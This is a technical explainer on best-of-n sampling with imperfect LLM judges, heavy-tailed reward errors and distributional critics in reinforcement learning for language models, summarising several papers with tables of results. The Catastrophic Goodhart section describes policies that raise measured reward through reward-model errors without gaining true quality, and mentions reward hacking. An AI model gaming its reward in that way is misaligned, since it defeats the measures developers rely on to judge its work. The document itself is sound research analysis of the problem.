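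The tie-breaking rule also affects the divergence. If a program broke ties alphabetically, every answer would have a distinct rank. With many rare answers, the divergence would then be close to 1.84, but the selected answers would be correct no more often.

Using the wrong divergence also distorts forecasts of the gain. Mroueh shows that if the scores' tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ², the average score can rise by at most √(2σ²·KL). For pass-or-fail scores at p = 0.5, σ² is 1/4. The true divergence limits the gain to 0.59, not far above the actual gain of 0.5. The usual formula gives a limit of 0.96, which is useless because the score can't rise by more than 0.5. (For lopsided pass rates, the σ² that describes the tails is larger than the ordinary variance, so gains of several standard deviations don't contradict the bound.)

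With pass-or-fail scores, no policy with the same true KL divergence can have a higher pass rate than best-of-n. The ideal solution for reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, if all rewards are distinct, best-of-n gives exactly this distribution only when F is an exponential curve that reaches 1 at some maximum reward. The theorem excludes ties, but the pass-or-fail case is easy to check. Both methods multiply the probability of every correct answer by one number and that of every wrong answer by another, so they give the same distribution whenever their pass rates are equal. A comparison that assigned best-of-n a divergence of 1.84 instead of 0.69 would wrongly make it look inefficient.

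### An audit of judge scores

High scores are useful only if they identify better answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100, and each answer also had a reference score that stood in for its true quality. Landesberg defines recovery as the share of the possible gain that the judge captures. A recovery of 0 per cent is no better than choosing at random, and 100 per cent is as good as always choosing the answer with the best reference score.

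Over all the answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but recovery was only 21.0 per cent. The judge chose the best answer 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for a random choice.

Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model, and these differences accounted for 74 per cent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 per cent in the reference scores. A judge that gives higher scores to answers to such prompts will have a good overall correlation, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.27.

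Ties were also a problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 67 per cent of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. At least two answers shared the highest score on 99 per cent of prompts, so the program nearly always had to choose between them at random. Some of these ties may have been fair, since two of the four answers came from the same model with the same instructions, but the reference scores tied in only 16 per cent of pairs.

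Landesberg compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation overstated how well every judge selected answers, but the best judge captured most of the possible gain, so weak recovery is not inherent in judge scores. The results also depend on which answers are compared. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt's candidates raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 per cent, without making the judge any better at separating good answers.

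Most developers who use best-of-n draw all the answers from one model. In a pilot that did this, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery was only 2.2 per cent despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had 24 prompts, so the exact figure is unreliable.

### Asking the judge to compare

Landesberg also tested whether GPT-5 could break ties by comparing answers directly. On 7,000 pairs, scoring the answers separately produced ties 59.8 per cent of the time, and comparing them directly did so 3.9 per cent of the time. Recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. In 3,662 of the pairs, the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed. GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9 per cent of these and was right 78.5 per cent of the time, so it could evidently often detect differences that its scores did not show. About 500 of all the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which makes both recovery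 figures somewhat too high.

With four answers to choose from, however, having the judge compare all six pairs gave lower recovery than scoring each answer separately. Recovery was 12.3 against 26.2 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts, and 68.6 against 79.8 per cent for GPT-5 on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. An earlier calculation on 3,741 prompts had favoured comparisons, by 51.3 to 20.7 per cent, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. GPT-5's recovery with separate scores was about 21 per cent in one test and 80 per cent in another, so results depend heavily on the sample. Developers would need to test both methods on their own prompts, with the number of answers they plan to use.

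Removing ties is not enough by itself. Landesberg averaged five judge scores for each answer, which reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 per cent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 per cent. Rescoring only the two leading answers when their scores were close gave 51.0 per cent accuracy, with 7.7 judge calls per prompt instead of 20. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function made no real difference, because it can't separate tied answers or change the order of the others.

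*Time to REFLECT* (2026) also found that judges of research agents were less accurate at picking a good result from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives than at picking it over a single flawed one. Some of this drop would occur even with random guessing, which is right half the time with one alternative but only a fifth of the time with four.

### When wrong answers have the heavier tail

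With an imperfect judge, drawing more answers can make the final choice worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain this by modelling the scores of correct and incorrect answers as separate distributions. If the pass rate is p, a sample of n answers contains about np correct and n(1 − p) incorrect answers. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one.

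Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are both Gaussian, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The highest of many scores from either distribution is roughly its mean plus σ√(2 log n), where n is the number of scores. For small n, the means matter most, and a good reward model gives correct answers the higher mean. For large n, the σ term dominates, so the highest score tends to come from the distribution with the wider spread. If wrong answers have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first as n grows and later falls towards zero.

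The turning point is roughly where the two highest scores are equal:

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if the wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, but about 3,000 if it is 1.25. Small errors in the estimated spreads can therefore change the recommended number of samples by a factor of several hundred.

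Accuracy can also fall at first and then rise as n grows. Going from one sample to two helps only if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, whereas accuracy at large n depends on the tails of the score distributions. Even when accuracy eventually approaches 100%, it rises more slowly than with a perfect checker, whose failure rate is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability that a single sample is correct. With Gaussian scores and a wider spread for correct answers, the failure rate falls only roughly as a power of n.

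Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 combinations of problem and model, with 10,000 answers for each. The problems came from mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests, and six reward models scored the answers. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. Accuracy improved more slowly than with a perfect checker, and in some settings it eventually declined.

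They also propose a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. As answers arrive, the program fits two Gaussians to their scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. After at least 32 answers, it stops if the lower Gaussian has the wider spread and the number of answers has passed the estimated n*. With a reward model that was especially prone to the problem, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples on datasets where accuracy declined with more samples. It did not improve accuracy where more samples kept helping. The rule depends on the two Gaussians matching right and wrong answers, so the estimated n* is meaningless if they match something else, such as two writing styles.

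The theory assumes continuous scores. Accuracy then usually tends to 0 or 1, and with Gaussian scores it settles in between only if correct and wrong answers have identical distributions. With whole-number grades, settling in between is normal, because some right and some wrong answers get full marks. Let c be the probability that a correct answer gets full marks and w the probability that a wrong one does. With random tie-breaking, accuracy tends to

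pc / (pc + (1 − p)w)

If p = 0.2, c = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the limit is 56 per cent. At least one of 16 answers gets full marks 96 per cent of the time, so drawing more would make little difference. Making the judge better at telling full-mark answers apart would help much more.

### Quality at the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, published in the same month, describe the problem with a single curve. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the scores, so that Q(0.99) is the quality of answers that outscore 99 per cent of the others. The expected quality of the best of N is

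V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·uᴺ⁻¹ du

At N = 64, the chosen answer has about a 50 per cent chance of coming from the top 1 per cent of scores, so a reward model can rank most answers well and still make poor selections. Only the order of the scores affects the curve of V against N. V can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere as the score rises. If Q rises and then falls, V has at most one peak.

Ties create flat stretches in Q. In their experiments, Gui and colleagues gave all tied answers the average quality of the tied set, which is exactly right when ties are broken at random. In the full-marks example above, Q is flat at 56 per cent across the top 18 per cent of answers, and V approaches that level.

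They also work out how Q behaves at the top if each score is true quality plus an independent error, and quality has a maximum. An extremely high score can come from high quality or a large error. With Gaussian errors, each further increase in the error is less likely than the last, so high quality becomes the better explanation and V keeps rising towards the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, the relative likelihood of the two explanations stays constant and V levels off. If half the answers are correct and worth 1, the rest are worth 0 and the errors have a Laplace scale of 1, V never exceeds 73 per cent. With heavier tails, an extreme score eventually carries almost no information about quality, and V returns to the average of a random answer.

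This is compatible with the result that Gaussian scores can make accuracy fall, because the two cases differ in whether the size of the error depends on quality. In tail competition, wrong answers can have larger errors than correct ones. Gui and colleagues prove that selection then eventually favours the quality level with the largest errors, even if that level is below average. In one simulation where this happened, the scores still put 82.8 per cent of pairs in the right order.

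Failures were uncommon with real reward models. Across 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers per prompt, the top eighth of the ranking was worse than average in 6 of the 65 combinations, and all six involved writing Python programs. With one reward model, accuracy peaked when choosing between two answers and then fell by 5.9 percentage points. With three others, choosing by score was worse from the start than choosing at random, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points at 32 answers.

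The team then used half of each dataset to choose a maximum number of samples and the other half to test it. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with using all 32 answers. Ordinary ranking accuracy and the quality of the top answers were about equally good at predicting where a limit would help. A measure of spread based on the scores alone predicted this no better than chance. Its failure is a reason to check a label-free stopping rule against some labelled answers, though the measure was simpler than the two-Gaussian fit.

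Failures may look rarer here than in the tests with 10,000 answers per problem because the samples were smaller. If two reward models differ only in the top 0.1 per cent of their rankings, the expected quality of the best of 32 answers can differ by at most 3 per cent of the quality range. For the best of 1,000, the limit is 63 per cent. An accuracy curve that rises up to n = 32 may therefore not keep rising up to n = 1,000.

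### Heavy-tailed errors

Heavy tails are also a danger in reinforcement learning. Developers commonly penalise KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the policy where the reward is reliable. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the measured reward has a heavy tail, meaning one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Some policies then have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small divergence. They define the measured reward as true utility plus an error, and if the heavy tail comes from the error, these policies may be no more useful than the original model.

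Suppose the probability of an error above t is 1/t² for every t of at least 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million answers and average 2,000. A policy that produces such errors in 1 per cent of its answers raises its average reward by about 20, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01 per cent of its answers, the average still rises by about 20, but the divergence falls to about 0.001. For a Gaussian reward with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.08 allows a gain of at most 0.4.

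Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selecting only answers that score above a very high threshold. If the errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail than utility does, the selected answers eventually become no better than average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, raising the threshold can increase utility without limit.

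Two open reward models showed little sign of heavy tails. Their scores for 16,000 answers written by a chat model looked roughly Gaussian. A search for token sequences with unusually high rewards found some, but they were so unlikely that using them 1 per cent of the time would add only 0.026 to the average reward at a divergence of 13.35. Sampling and searching can miss rare cases, though, and both reward models are now old.

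Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that choosing the highest-scoring answer improves quality if the errors depend on quality. In the paper's example, utility has a standard normal distribution. Errors are Gaussian with a variance of 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and are zero otherwise. The highest scores then come from ordinary answers with large errors, so the average utility of those answers tends to zero, the same as for a random answer. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why strong optimisation reduced quality in earlier experiments even though the reward models seemed light-tailed.

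Later discussion has focused on whether errors or utility have the heavier tail. In a comment on *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, a forum version of the argument, a reader asked why errors should have heavier tails than utility. The reply was that reward hacking often produces very high rewards, but that errors might be smaller than utility if the reward model is as capable as the policy and keeps learning from new data. Yano and colleagues add that a heavy tail in the overall scores can be harmless for best-of-n if it comes from correct answers. The number of samples also matters. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality peaked and declined within 512 samples when errors had moderately heavy tails, but was still rising at 512 when errors were closer to Gaussian.

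Pass-or-fail rewards and whole-number grades can't have heavy tails, because they have a maximum. A developer can prevent heavy tails in other rewards by capping them, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this can remove real differences. An agent that trades shares, for example, would have no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond the cap. Capping also creates a new point mass. If the reward for a faster program stops rising at a speed-up of 4, best-of-n can't distinguish a program that runs 4 times faster from one that runs 40 times faster.

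## Critics that learn the whole distribution of returns

Best-of-n selection depends on the distribution of scores among finished answers. A critic can predict a similar distribution while the model is still writing. The return, Z, is the total reward from the current token to the end of the answer. An ordinary critic outputs only the expected return, V. In distributional reinforcement learning, the critic estimates how likely each possible return is, and V is the average of that distribution.

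Suppose one unfinished solution is certain to earn half marks and another has an even chance of full marks or none. An ordinary critic gives both a value of 0.5, while a distributional critic can distinguish them.

### Bins and quantiles

The two main ways of representing the distribution come from agents that played Atari video games. In 2017, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced C51, which used the categorical form and predicted a probability for each of 51 fixed returns. A categorical critic divides the range of possible returns into m bins with centres zᵢ and outputs a probability pᵢ for each bin. Training turns each target return into target probabilities qᵢ and minimises the cross-entropy, −Σ qᵢ log pᵢ. The expected return is Σ pᵢzᵢ.

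The developer has to choose the range in advance. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a narrow range cuts off extreme returns and a wide one makes the bins too coarse. Their critic learns its range during training. This worked about as well as a fixed range on most simulated control tasks and better on a few. With pass-or-fail rewards, the range is known to be 0 to 1.

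The quantile form, introduced later in 2017 with the agent QR-DQN, fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. For a given level τ, the critic predicts the value below which a fraction τ of returns fall. Its loss per unit of error is τ when the prediction is too low and 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.9, the loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so the prediction settles where 90 per cent of returns are below it. The average of the predictions at many evenly spaced levels approximates V.

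Quantiles suit pass-or-fail returns poorly. If the chance of success is 0.3, every quantile below the 0.7 level is 0 and every quantile above it is 1. Many quantile critics also use the Huber loss, which squares small errors, often those up to a size of 1. No error on a pass-or-fail return is larger than that, so the critic no longer learns quantiles. When the chance of success is p, its best prediction at level τ is

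τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

and the average over all levels is too high when p is below one half. At p = 0.05 it is about 0.12, so a common default setting can make the critic too optimistic about hard prompts.

### Why pass-or-fail returns have no hidden shape

Many language-model tasks have a single pass-or-fail reward at the end and no discounting. The return from any point in an answer is then 0 or 1, and V is the probability that it is 1. V determines the whole distribution, so a distributional critic provides no additional information. PPO would not use such information anyway, because it calculates advantages from V alone. If a categorical critic improves training on such a task, it must be because V is easier to learn in that form.

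That is plausible, because cross-entropy gives more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Suppose a critic overestimates the probability of success by 0.09. Squared error increases by 0.0081 whether the true probability is 0.5 or 0.01. For a critic with two outcomes, cross-entropy increases by 0.016 when the true probability is 0.5 and by 0.071 when it is 0.01. Training with cross-entropy therefore corrects overestimates more strongly on prompts that the model almost never solves.

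A better estimate can help only to a limited extent. If the program uses complete returns, the advantage of a token is Z − V, where V depends only on the text before that token. As with any valid baseline, errors in V then make the updates noisier without changing their average, apart from the effects of PPO's limit on probability changes. The mean squared advantage is p(1 − p) + (V − p)². At p = 0.2, this is 0.16 for a perfect critic and 0.32 for one that predicts 0.6.

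### Testing a categorical critic

*Start Classifying* (2026) accepts that an ordinary critic is valid for pass-or-fail returns and tests whether a categorical one is easier to train. Its method, HL-Gauss, uses 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1 and replaces each target return with a narrow bell curve whose standard deviation is three quarters of a bin. For a return of 0, the nearest bin gets about 49 per cent of the target probability and its two neighbours get 26 and 20 per cent. The bins extend past 0 and 1 to avoid cutting the curves centred there in half. The bell curve only smooths the target and doesn't imply that returns are Gaussian. PPO uses the average of the predicted distribution and is otherwise unchanged.

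The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 answers per maths problem. The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in per cent. The three critics just below HL-Gauss are controls. The two-bin critic predicts only pass or fail. The one-hot critic has 101 bins but puts all the target probability in the bin nearest the target value, and the two-hot critic splits it between the two nearest bins so that their weighted average equals that value.

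| Method | Average accuracy | At least one success in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, HL-Gauss critic | 18.74 | 48.06 |
| PPO, two-bin critic | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| PPO, one-hot critic | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| PPO, two-hot critic | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| PPO, ordinary critic | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| DAPO, no critic | 16.00 | 42.34 |
| Untrained | 4.62 | 40.74 |

With each of the four critics trained with cross-entropy, the model solved more problems at least once in 256 attempts than with the ordinary critic, but with two of them its average accuracy was lower. HL-Gauss did best on both measures. *Start Classifying* concludes that neither the larger output layer nor binary classification explains the whole gain, and attributes part of it to smoothing.

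The one-hot and two-hot results cast doubt on that explanation. The program learned from complete returns, so every target on the maths task was 0 or 1. With these bins, the two-hot target puts 92 per cent of its probability in the same bin as the one-hot target and 8 per cent in the next one. Yet average accuracy differed between the two by 2.7 points, almost as much as HL-Gauss's 2.9-point lead over the ordinary critic. Increasing the standard deviation of the bell curve from 0.75 to 1 bin lowered accuracy from 18.74 to 17.00. Each variant appears to have had one training run, so some of these differences may be chance. The smoothing also spans only a few bins around 0 and 1, so it can't teach the critic that 0.3 is close to 0.4.

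The comparison with the ordinary critic is more convincing because HL-Gauss also did better in three other settings. It raised average accuracy from 15.33 to 17.18 with Qwen3-4B-Base, from 37.45 to 39.15 on maths with a code tool, and from 44.91 to 47.13 on questions that required searching. Including the main experiment, HL-Gauss scored higher on all 19 benchmarks, but these results came from only four pairs of training runs.

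The HL-Gauss critic also predicted success more accurately than the ordinary critic. *Start Classifying* stopped solutions to AIME 2024 problems at four points and estimated the true chance of success from 256 continuations of each. The HL-Gauss critic's Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 19 per cent lower. The difference was largest on solutions that were more likely to fail than succeed, where the HL-Gauss critic scored 0.121 and the ordinary critic 0.296. However, PPO uses the critic's predictions on training problems, where the difference may be smaller than on these test problems.

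The average advantages reported in *Start Classifying* are also weaker evidence for HL-Gauss than they seem. They were +0.23 for correct answers and −0.60 for wrong ones with the ordinary critic, and +0.46 and −0.47 with HL-Gauss, which the paper treats as a healthier balance. But a well-calibrated critic's advantages average zero over all answers, so the average penalty divided by the average bonus should equal p/(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate. The two should be the same size only when half the answers are correct. At a pass rate of 25 per cent, the penalty should be a third of the bonus.

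Classification doesn't help every critic. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small corrections to existing robot-control policies. On two difficult tasks, an ordinary critic learned at least as quickly as C51 and two kinds of quantile critic. The corrections mainly shifted the average return, which squared error already targets. Normalising the critic's internal activations helped much more than changing its loss.

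### When the shape changes the best policy

The full distribution is useful when the goal is something other than average reward. One common goal is the average reward minus η times the KL divergence from the original model, where η is the strength of the penalty. The best policy for this goal multiplies the original probability of each complete answer by exp(reward/η), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

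To see how that policy chooses its next token, add up these weights over all the answers that begin with a given token. The total is the token's original probability times the average of exp(Z/η), where Z is the return when the original model finishes the answer. On the reward scale, the token is therefore worth

Q = η log E[exp(Z/η)]

and the best policy multiplies the token's original probability by exp(Q/η).

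With η = 0.1, a certain return of 0.5 is worth 0.5. An even chance of 0 or 1 has the same average but is worth 0.1 · log(0.5e¹⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 0.93. If one token leads to the certain return, another leads to the even chance, and the original model is equally likely to choose either token, the best policy chooses the second token about 74 times as often as the first.

This reflects the model's control over the outcome rather than a preference for risk. Success depends on the words that the model writes next, so a better policy can steer towards the half of the continuations that succeed. The resulting KL divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69, which becomes a penalty of 0.07 after multiplying by η and leaves 0.93 of the reward of 1.

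Rare high returns matter even more. If returns of 0, 1 and 3 occur in the same proportions as in the example group, the average is 0.625. The value is 1.34 at η = 1 and 2.79 at η = 0.1, and it approaches the average as η increases.

With pass-or-fail returns, the formula becomes η log(1 + p(e^(1/η) − 1)), so the critic still only has to estimate p. The full distribution adds information when rewards are graded or continuous.

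A policy gradient with the same KL penalty aims for the same policy without predicting this distribution. It keeps drawing new answers from the current policy, so average rewards are enough. The formula above needs the distribution because it uses the original model's answers to calculate how a better policy would perform.

### Steering a model with Q♯

*Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an algorithm on this formula, which earlier researchers had derived. The algorithm leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate critic to adjust the model's token probabilities. In training, the model writes with the critic's adjustments up to a random point and finishes the answer without them, and the critic learns to predict the resulting reward. This is repeated with the improved critic so that the training data include the kinds of text the adjusted model produces. For pass-or-fail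 rewards, the critic predicts the probability of a pass. For other rewards, it can divide the possible values into bins and predict a probability for each. The distribution the critic learns doesn't depend on η, so a developer can change the strength of the penalty without retraining.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the guided policy approaches the best one if the critic can represent the true distribution. The theorem covers settings where each action has a predictable result, as when a model adds a token to its text. The total shortfall grows with the square root of the number of training rounds in the worst case, but only logarithmically when exp(Z/η) varies little.

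The guarantee is weaker for hard problems. Its simplified version for pass-or-fail rewards contains the largest value of 1/p. This is infinite if the original model can reach a point where success is impossible, such as just after a wrong final answer. The general version stays finite but can include a factor of e^(1/η), which is about 22,000 at η = 0.1.

The maths experiments compared Q♯ with controlled decoding, which also steers the original model but multiplies token probabilities by exp(average return/η). The critic had 1 billion parameters. Accuracy is the percentage of problems the model got right with a single answer.

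| Model and test | Original | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, grade-school maths | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school maths | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| Llama 3 8B, competition maths | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition maths | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

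Q♯ was 0.6 to 2.2 points more accurate than controlled decoding and stayed much closer to the original model. The rewards were pass-or-fail, so the success rate p describes the whole distribution, and Q♯'s advantage can't come from having more information about it. The two methods differ in how they use p. At η = 0.1, Q♯ multiplies a token's probability by a number almost proportional to p. If two tokens have success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, Q♯ favours the first by a factor of 2, while controlled decoding favours it by a factor of 55. At success rates of 0.02 and 0.01, the factors are 2 and 1.1. Controlled decoding therefore favours the better token too strongly when success is likely and barely favours it when success is rare.

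An ablation also supports the idea that cross-entropy makes learning easier. Replacing squared error with a distributional loss raised validation accuracy from 81.4 to 82.3 on grade-school maths and from 65.4 to 67.4 on competition maths.

In another test, models had to find a path through a star-shaped graph. Q♯ was almost always right, while ordinary policy-gradient training never got beyond guessing the first step. But controlled decoding did about as well as Q♯, so the result supports steering with a critic but doesn't show that modelling the whole distribution helps.

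This formula can overvalue tokens when rewards are noisy. Suppose a checker randomly accepts a wrong answer once in 1,000 attempts. At η = 0.1, the formula gives a token that always leads to wrong answers a value of 0.31, although its average reward is only 0.001. The derivation assumes that the text determines the reward, so that a policy can steer towards high rewards, but a policy can't steer towards random errors.

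### Quantile critics under noisy rewards

*DVPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a quantile critic designed for noisy rewards. The critic has three output layers that each predict 200 quantiles, and DVPO averages their predictions. It then calculates an advantage at each quantile level and passes the average of the 200 advantages to PPO.

Those calculations only add, subtract and multiply by constants, so averaging at the end gives the same advantage as averaging the 200 quantiles first and using the result as an ordinary V. The policy update doesn't use the shape of the distribution, so learning that shape can help only by changing how the critic learns the average.

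DVPO tries to do this with seven additional terms in the critic's loss. Among other things, they reduce the spread of the lowest quantiles, to limit the influence of misleading low rewards, and keep the highest ones spread out, to preserve signs of promising answers. It is unclear what this means for pass-or-fail returns, whose lowest and highest values are always 0 and 1. A wrong label also looks the same as a right one in such a distribution, since both only change the probability of a 1.

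*DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the separate quantiles with a flow model, which uses a learned velocity field to turn each random number into a possible return. PPO again uses only the average advantage.

Both papers trained Qwen3-8B on maths or science questions. The reference answers were majority votes over five of the model's own answers, so some were wrong. The table gives average accuracy over the same seven maths and science benchmarks, with baseline figures from the DVPO experiments.

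| Method | Trained on maths | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 34.64 | 34.64 |
| GRPO | 35.28 | 35.77 |
| Dr. GRPO | 36.75 | 36.25 |
| Reinforce++ | 36.65 | 37.72 |
| PPO | 34.72 | 37.34 |
| DVPO | 39.70 | 39.63 |
| DFPO | 39.34 | 40.25 |

DVPO beat PPO by 5.0 points after maths training and 2.3 after science training. In the DFPO experiments, DFPO's strongest competitor was FlowRL, which scored 38.78 and 38.37. Those experiments did not include DVPO, which scored slightly higher than DFPO after maths training. It is unclear which of the two is better, because Dr. GRPO scored 1.5 points higher after maths training in the DFPO experiments than in the DVPO ones.

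These benchmarks provide weak evidence for such comparisons. DVPO's overall lead over PPO is 5.0 points, and more than half of that comes from a 20-point lead on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On GPQA, a science test that normally has four choices per question, every method scored between 2 and 6 per cent. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so many answers were probably unfinished or in the wrong format.

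In the ablations, quantiles alone did not seem to help. After science training, DVPO without its control on the tails scored 36.44, below ordinary PPO's 37.34. In the DFPO experiments, adding only the basic distributional loss gave 36.63. DVPO was sensitive to its settings. The chosen tail setting of 0.1 gave 39.63, while 0.05 and 0.2 gave 36.97 and 37.41, and using 500 quantiles instead of 200 gave 37.64. If the developers chose these settings from benchmark results, the headline figures are too high.

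Both methods were more useful for preventing collapse in dialogue training, where a reward model supplied noisy rewards. In the DVPO experiments, GRPO's average score fell from 86.26 per cent before training to 28.75, while DVPO's reached 86.79. In the DFPO experiments, PPO's score had fallen to 61.55 after 1,000 steps, while DFPO's was 87.31. DVPO and DFPO scored hardly better than the untrained model, so they mostly kept training from making the model worse.

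*DisPPO* also reports improvements with a quantile critic on maths, database queries, tool use and training on human preferences, though it needs slightly more resources to train. *Beyond Scalar Critics*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, uses the distribution to change the advantages themselves by amplifying informative tails, and reports a 24.1 per cent overall improvement over PPO. This changes the objective, but with pass-or-fail returns any such adjustment depends only on the success rate p, so it amounts to weighting some success rates more than others. Objectives such as TailRL's can also emphasise high rewards without a critic.

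### Whether a critic is worth its cost

A developer who already uses PPO can try a categorical critic with almost no extra computation. Changing the output from 1 number to 101 increases the critic's parameter count by about 0.006 per cent, and *Start Classifying* found no meaningful change in training time.

Adding a critic to GRPO greatly increases the memory needed for training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that PPO's four models together need nearly four times the memory of the policy alone. An automatic checker removes the need for a reward model. The critic's share of the memory is larger than its parameter count suggests, because a model in training also needs memory for gradients and optimiser state. A typical set-up uses about 16 bytes per parameter for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one, so a critic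 with 7 billion parameters adds roughly 112 gigabytes.

A critic can provide a signal even when every answer in a group gets the same reward. If all eight answers to a prompt fail and the critic predicted a 30 per cent chance of success, each gets an advantage of about −0.3 at the start of the answer, instead of zero. A critic can also help locate mistakes. If an algebra error lowers the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.05, GRPO still gives every token in the answer the same advantage. A critic can assign the loss of 0.55 to the step with the error, but only if training uses the change in V between tokens instead of complete returns. Errors in V can then bias the update. The *Start Classifying* runs used complete returns, so they avoided this bias but assigned credit to individual steps less precisely.

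In those runs, PPO with an ordinary critic matched DAPO on maths, with 15.88 per cent against 16.00. It scored higher on search questions, with 44.91 against 43.60, and on maths with a code tool, with 37.45 against 33.35. Critics may be more useful when a task involves several steps, but three comparisons are too few to be sure. PPO also used the same number of answers per prompt as DAPO, so the runs don't show whether a critic could offset the computation it adds by making large groups unnecessary.

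A smaller critic would need less compute. Zhou and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with a 1-billion-parameter critic, which raised the model's accuracy on competition maths from 60.6 to 63.1 per cent. A 3-billion-parameter critic raised it to 64.1 per cent. This method avoids updating the large model, but the critic has to run every time the model generates an answer, whereas a developer can discard a PPO critic after training.
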